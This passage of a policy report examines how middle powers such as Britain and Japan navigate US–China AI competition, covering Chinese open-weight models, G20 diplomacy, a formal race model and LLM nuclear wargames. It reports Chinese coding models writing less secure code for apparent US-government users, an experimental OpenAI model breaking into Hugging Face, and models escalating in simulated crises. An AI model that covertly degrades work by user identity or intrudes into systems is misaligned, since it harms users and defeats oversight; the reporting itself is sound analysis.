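Analysts disagree about how hard middle powers should press the United States. Leicht suggests that a coalition could threaten to limit its supplies, or in the extreme to sell some of them to China, unless it got chips in return. Brookings thinks such threats would cause the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Forethought recommends helping the United States beat China and making that help conditional. The last approach seems the most practical, because a threat to stop deliveries is hard to believe when stopping them would ruin the seller. A seller that asks for guaranteed access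 in exchange for a new factory or data centre loses nothing if Washington refuses.

New specialities take a long time to build. Vietnam hopes to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge. A country can also lose a speciality it already has when a foreign company buys it. Chatham House calls Google's purchase of the London company DeepMind in 2014, for over $500 million, a major strategic loss for Britain. The loss is clearer in hindsight, and DeepMind might have achieved much less without Google's money and computers.

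### Running open-weight models, including Chinese ones

American allies use Chinese AI models more than their governments publicize. In March, Rakuten launched AI 3.0, partly funded by the Japanese government, as Japan's largest model, and its configuration files showed it was based on DeepSeek V3. Abeja, another Japanese developer with public funding, built on Alibaba's Qwen, as did the makers of Singapore's Sea-Lion (Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*).

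Price is one reason middle powers want a say in AI development. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models accessed over the internet can cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones. Another reason is control. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* reports that after an experimental OpenAI model broke into the American company Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines because hosted models had blocked the work. A military cyber unit could easily face the same problem.

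Users can keep their copy of an open model permanently, but they still depend on the supplier for the next version. Sharma regards this dependence as the real lesson of Huawei, whose power came from customers having to return to it. The dependence is weak for now, because a ministry can retrain its software on an American open model fairly quickly. It will grow if engineers, tools and adapted versions accumulate around Chinese models. Licences can also impose conditions. Moonshot gives away Kimi K3, for example, but requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement.

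The security risk is harder to judge. An ally that runs a Chinese model on disconnected machines need not send any data to China, but the model may still behave badly in ways its users don't notice. In May the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and one American one. Three of the Chinese models wrote less secure code when the user appeared to work for the US government, and Qwen3-Coder produced about 130% more vulnerabilities in one such test. The fourth, Kimi K2.5, had the best security score of all five models. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that Booz Allen found no proof of back doors or deliberate sabotage. This was a single experiment, so armies should repeat it with their own tasks before drawing firm conclusions.

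Political censorship is easier to demonstrate. In the same trials, MiniMax's model refused 80% of coding tasks that touched on subjects sensitive to Beijing, and it repeatedly declined to check the code of an American weapons system. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, a study of the Japanese market, found that some models that Japanese companies had retrained from Chinese ones still followed the Chinese models' political line. A model that avoids the subject of Taiwan would be a poor choice for Japanese intelligence analysts.

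The November report by two US House committees is mainly about American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash. The committees make 12 recommendations, including banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). Uren finds the report vague about the actual danger. The committees warn that ordinary security tests might miss problems in Chinese models, but that is true of any model. Their argument about long-term dependence is more convincing, and it applies equally to allies.

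If Congress adopts the ban on contract work, a British or Japanese company that sells to the Pentagon might have to show that no Chinese model was used in making the product. The committees also want a US national open-weight programme, with public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This may be the most useful of the 12 recommendations for allies, because a good American open model would give them a copy to keep without the complications of using a Chinese one, although the US government would still decide, directly or indirectly, whether there was a second version.

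### Whether hedging costs an ally its access

Using several suppliers makes a country less dependent on any one of them, but it may also annoy them. In 2025 Malaysia announced a sovereign AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

Washington may want its partners to stay out of other AI initiatives, not just Chinese ones. Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning that members could not also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. But the draft doesn't name China, and Brookings warns that officials could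 use the same words against a purely European and Asian project. American retaliation, according to Brookings, might include new licence conditions on chips, stricter cloud contracts and pressure through security ties.

There are good replies to this objection. Reuters could not establish whether anyone would send the letter. Kazakhstan both joined the Chinese organisation and signed Pax Silica, and Japan is a member of Pax Silica even though it has helped pay for models based on Chinese weights. The United States also needs Dutch, Japanese and Korean technology to make its own chips, so it would hurt itself by punishing those countries.

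The danger is greater for Britain, which has no equivalent of ASML and gets much of its intelligence through the American alliance. Joining a rival bloc or putting a Chinese model on a military network would be risky. Britain could hedge more safely by keeping its data in formats that other suppliers can read and testing replacement models in advance. Washington would have little reason to object to those steps, and they would make a cut-off less damaging.

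### Britain as a broker

Britain hopes to gain influence another way, as an honest broker that helps the larger powers and other countries agree on rules. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) offers some theoretical support, arguing that "technological swing states" can be vital intermediaries as the United States and China divide the world between them. But Britain is an awkward candidate because it belongs to the American intelligence and defence system. In his first speech to the United Nations, on 22 September, Burnham announced both a push for global AI principles and a new defence AI partnership with the United States (Stan (2026), in *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership*), so Beijing has little reason to see him as neutral.

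Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly.
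- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four specifically addresses armed forces. AISI will publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI had just warned him in a letter that there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much stronger systems.

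Hours before Burnham's speech, President Trump told the same assembly that the United States opposes any global scheme to control AI. He also posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States can block a compact or weaken it until it requires nothing.

Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, is more hopeful. He and his colleagues examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI as a race or a rivalry. The G20 also agreed on a set of AI principles in 2019, but they are not binding, and the United States cut China off from its best chips during the same period. G20 members can agree on friendly language about AI, but it is much harder for them to agree to let outsiders inspect their companies.

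### What AISI's skill is worth

AISI gives Britain expertise in testing AI models that most middle powers lack. Its budget is roughly eight times that of the American testing centre, which has about $10 million a year. Many governments have nobody who could do such testing, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules somewhat similar to AISI's approach. A good testing method can therefore influence American policy even while the president rejects international rules.

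However, the September restrictions showed that AISI's skill makes it worth consulting but gives it no veto. Britain would have more leverage if a group of governments refused to buy models for sensitive work until AISI or a similar body had tested them, because a developer that withheld a model from testing would lose sales. Britain alone is probably too small a market for this to work, but a group that included the EU, Japan and South Korea might be large enough.

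Leicht doubts that much of this diplomacy can work. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, he argues that no international agreement can bind a US government that regards control of its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. The EU wrote the most ambitious AI law of any middle power and has repeatedly delayed parts of it. According to a separate Chatham House study they cite, real coordination is likely only after a cross-border AI crisis. On this view, the compact may have no effect even if Britain secures it.

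Schwab and colleagues accept that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that restrain frontier companies. But they argue that these states can still build what any later agreement would need, such as shared ways to report incidents and test models, and can pass binding domestic laws without waiting for Washington. This is reasonable, especially if a crisis comes, because governments will probably use whatever system already exists.

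It is less certain that national laws can change the models themselves. Some experts think a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just write more paperwork for Europe. Others note that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. If they are right, a few large markets could set a standard for all customers of the developers that want to sell there. Britain has not tried this yet, and it is asking the G20 for independent checks on developers, which British law does not require.

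## Does the competition make these countries safer?

Staying ahead of China protects the United States and its allies against some dangers, most clearly cyberattacks, but hurrying to stay ahead creates others. People disagree about which dangers are greater and whether China would slow down if the United States did.

### The case for racing

Supporters of the race rely first on deterrence, the idea that a government is less likely to start a fight it expects to lose. The Trump administration regards a technological lead as the best defence against the Chinese models now used in cyberattacks, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Agree on Human Control for AI Military Decisions*. A lead helps with cyber defence, but it's less clear that it deters anyone, because a rival has to know about a strength to fear it and governments keep their best cyber tools secret.

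Supporters also fear that if China took the lead, its hackers would gain the head start in cyber operations that the United States now has.

The third argument is that China would not match any restraint. "The United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes", President Trump told reporters in September after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he put the American lead at a year or more, which is longer than the recent measurements suggest. Realist scholars of international relations make the same argument about states in general. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites E.H. Carr and John Mearsheimer, who argued that rivals will exploit a state that holds back because no higher authority can enforce a bargain between states.

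Some evidence suggests that China would not slow down if the United States did. Beijing publicly called for caution in 2023, but the PLA still requested drone swarms and deepfakes. Among American companies, OpenAI quickly took on Pentagon work that Anthropic had lost by keeping its limits. But neither government has slowed down to see how the other would respond, so the claim about China is still a prediction. Chinese officials could make the same prediction about Washington and cite Trump's remarks as evidence.

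### The case against

Critics of arms races point to the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, so both arm and neither becomes safer. The political scientist Robert Jervis described how leaders misread each other's intentions and spiral into hostility from a harmless beginning. The PLA's request for AI that picks out submarines in sonar data could fit this pattern. China may want it to protect its coast, but American planners have to assume that it threatens their submarines, and their response will look threatening to China. Software makes the problem worse because outsiders can't judge its purpose as easily as a ship's.

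Some uses of AI are less provocative than others. For example, using it to repair a country's own networks threatens nobody, although a model that finds security flaws to repair can also be used to find flaws to attack.

Competition also gives governments a reason to test less. Hegseth openly accepted this tradeoff when he ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment". A badly tested system may harm civilians or a country's own troops, whether or not China gets ahead.

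Finally, AI could make a crisis escalate faster. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues that AI's speed may be a weakness in a crisis, when leaders sometimes need to slow things down so tempers can cool. Payne cites a related warning from James Johnson, who wrote *AI and the Bomb* (2023), that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could disrupt the careful signalling that helps prevent nuclear war. If each side expects the other to strike within minutes, each has a reason to let software act sooner. Human approval gives little protection when nobody has time to check, as the rushed targeting behind the Iran school strike showed.

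### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model the argument about testing mathematically. Their model describes a race to build the first extremely powerful AI, but they suggest it also applies to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, *s*. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

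A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety settles at:

*leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity* (or 1, if the result is larger)

The table applies this to two teams with an enmity of 0.5.

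| | Narrow lead | Wide lead |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's capability | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Follower's capability | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Lead | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Leader's safety | 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Chance of disaster | 80% | 20% |

In the narrow race the leader scores 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. To beat that, the follower would have to cut its safety below 0.1, which would make its victory worth less than 0.1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 20% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, which is worth 0.1, so it has no reason to cut further. If the leader chose a safety of 0.3 instead, the follower would overtake, because winning with a safety just under 0.2 is worth more than the 0.15 it could expect from losing. Greater hostility makes both races more dangerous. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises to 90% with the narrow lead and 60% with the wide one.

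Supporters of racing can cite this result, but a longer lead makes the leader safer only because the leader uses it to take precautions. Trump claims a lead of at least a year and refuses to slow down, and Hegseth wants each new model in use within 30 days. A government that acts this way can face the same risks as one with a narrow lead, even if it is far ahead.

Parts of the model fit the United States and China quite well. They are hostile, each watches the other's progress, and American officials cite the race as a reason to remove obstacles such as testing. Other assumptions fit badly:

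- **One winner.** Military AI has no finishing line, and a country that gets a model seven months late still gets it. The assumption would fit better if AI research began to speed itself up so much that the leader could not be caught.
- **One kind of disaster.** In the model, a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Most military failures are smaller and hurt some people much more than others.
- **Precautions only slow a team down.** A commander also wants weapons that work, and testing helps with that. An army that fields an unreliable targeting system may lose to one that waited.
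- **Each team decides for itself as a unit.** In the United States, private companies build the models and sometimes hold them back, whatever the government wants.

In the model, more information can make disaster more likely. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that could lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The chance rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if both teams know both capabilities. A team that sees a rival just behind it has a reason to cut precautions that a team with no information lacks. But full knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability when enmity is low and cutting precautions brings a large advantage.

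The United States and China should still know something about each other's progress, because a government that cannot see what its rival is doing may assume the worst, which is how the security dilemma starts. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Their warning about rivals knowing more about each other applies to information about capability. Their model does not cover sharing information about accidents or safety methods, which seems much safer than sharing a list of each side's newest abilities.

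### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have had language models play national leaders to test whether fears of faster escalation are justified. Payne, a professor at King's College London, ran the best-known recent experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

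At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents backed down in response to nuclear threats only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and the simulation's random accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's lesser nuclear moves into it.

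Deadlines changed the results sharply. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but it escalated much further and won six of eight games when there was one. A model that passes a safety test without time pressure might therefore fail under it.

Payne connects GPT-5.2's early losses to the realists' warning about restraint, but the game's rules made those losses likely. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won, so restraint was nearly a losing move. The game also stopped at the deadline, so a model that struck on the last turn faced no consequences. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that 46 accidents occurred in the 21 games and that some of Payne's totals include the escalations those accidents caused.

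League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got very different results from Payne's. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. Nuclear weapons were used only in the third, when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. They suspect that the goals cause the escalation, not a tendency of the models. However, they ran each version only a few times, and their players could describe their moves freely instead of picking from a menu, as in Payne's games, so they can't say which difference mattered.

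In the largest experiment, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) from CSIS and Scale AI collected about 380,000 answers from eight American and Chinese models to questions based on 151 scenarios. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. The most escalatory model, GLM, and the least escalatory, ERNIE, were both Chinese, so a model's country of origin was a poor guide to how escalatory it was.

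The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked an escalation question five times, the model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. If a model is used as a military adviser, this inconsistency may be more worrying than a steady bias, which officers could learn to allow for.

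The language used can also affect whether an AI model chooses a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a board game where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. In an evenly balanced game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language. The instructions rewarded winning and did not mention civilians, so the launch rates mean little on their own. The gap between languages is more informative because everything else was meant to stay the same.

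These experiments don't predict what would happen in a real command. The models gave orders or advice in games, whereas a real president has advisers, legal limits, allies to consult and a personal fear of nuclear war. Most of the experiments had no human players for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite one earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. The models tested are also older than the best now available, and a military system would add its own instructions and data, which could make the answers more or less aggressive.

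The experiments give good reason to distrust a single test of a model's judgement. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames run with language models should not inform military plans or policy without a safety case that others can audit. That would be a sensible condition for Ender's Foundry, the Pentagon's simulation project, and for the PLA's wargaming software.

### What the United States and China have agreed

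Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached the first agreement in Lima in November 2024. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Chinese summary contained the same point. The statement created no inspections and did not commit the two countries to further talks. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so software could still assess a warning of attack or draw up the options a president chooses from.

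Trump and Xi went further at two of their meetings in 2026. In Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (which the White House now calls "super intelligence") and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet. China's foreign ministry added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on communicating in a crisis.

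This kind of channel could be useful after an accident. In Payne's games, only the side that had an accident knew it was one, and the opponent took it for a deliberate attack. A phone line would let the first side explain, but this would help only if the other side answered and believed the explanation.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites a vaguer account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

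Bessent's version contains two standards. The first covers every military decision, and the second covers only major actions, which he did not define. A drone that picked and attacked a single truck without human approval would break the first but perhaps not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding also doesn't stop either country from building anything.

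### Wider rules

Other countries have tried to set rules at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 50 countries endorsed the text from The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at first. The United States and China were not among them, and RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that this was the first REAIM text that neither country endorsed.

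Delegates blamed some of the hesitation to sign the declaration on tension between Washington and its European allies, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). A later list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, including Britain, France and Ukraine but not Russia. Britain has therefore endorsed principles that the United States, its closest military partner, has not.

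The text sets out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and thorough testing. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is not aimed at armed forces and would add little to these principles.

The talks most likely to produce binding rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some states of using this rule to prevent progress. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a call to negotiate an agreement.

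The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. The treaty's members gave a group of government experts two years to write an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and still wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

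In the meantime, existing law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever software they use. These duties cover the effects of an attack but don't require a human to approve each target.

### Why compliance is hard to check

Inspectors can count missiles and photograph silos, but they may not be able to tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for a human to approve its target, because the difference is in the software. An army could show inspectors a drone that requires approval and install software that doesn't the next day. Drones that work under jamming make inspection harder, since they may need a human's approval while the radio link works and attack without it once the link fails.

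Evidence from the battlefield is limited too. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information is often not enough to show how much humans were involved in a particular attack. In the Zaporizhzhia case, investigators had wreckage to examine, which they might not have after an attack at sea or behind enemy lines.

Armed forces could keep secure records of who approved each strike and let outsiders inspect them. A record might prove that an officer pressed a button, but not that the officer had time to look at the target or understood why the software had chosen it. Opening the records would also show rivals how an army finds its targets and what its sensors miss. Even the REAIM text asks states to share information about their oversight only "where consistent with national security", according to The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip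 Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*.

Some promises need less checking because each side has its own reason to keep them. No leader wants to lose control of a nuclear arsenal, whatever the rival does, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now promised in some form to keep humans in charge of using their nuclear weapons. Either side can easily test an incident channel by calling it. Limits on drones and targeting software need more checking because a country that secretly broke them could gain an advantage in battle. The Geneva experts have until late 2028 to propose rules for autonomous weapons, and by then both sides' armed forces will probably have many more of these weapons.
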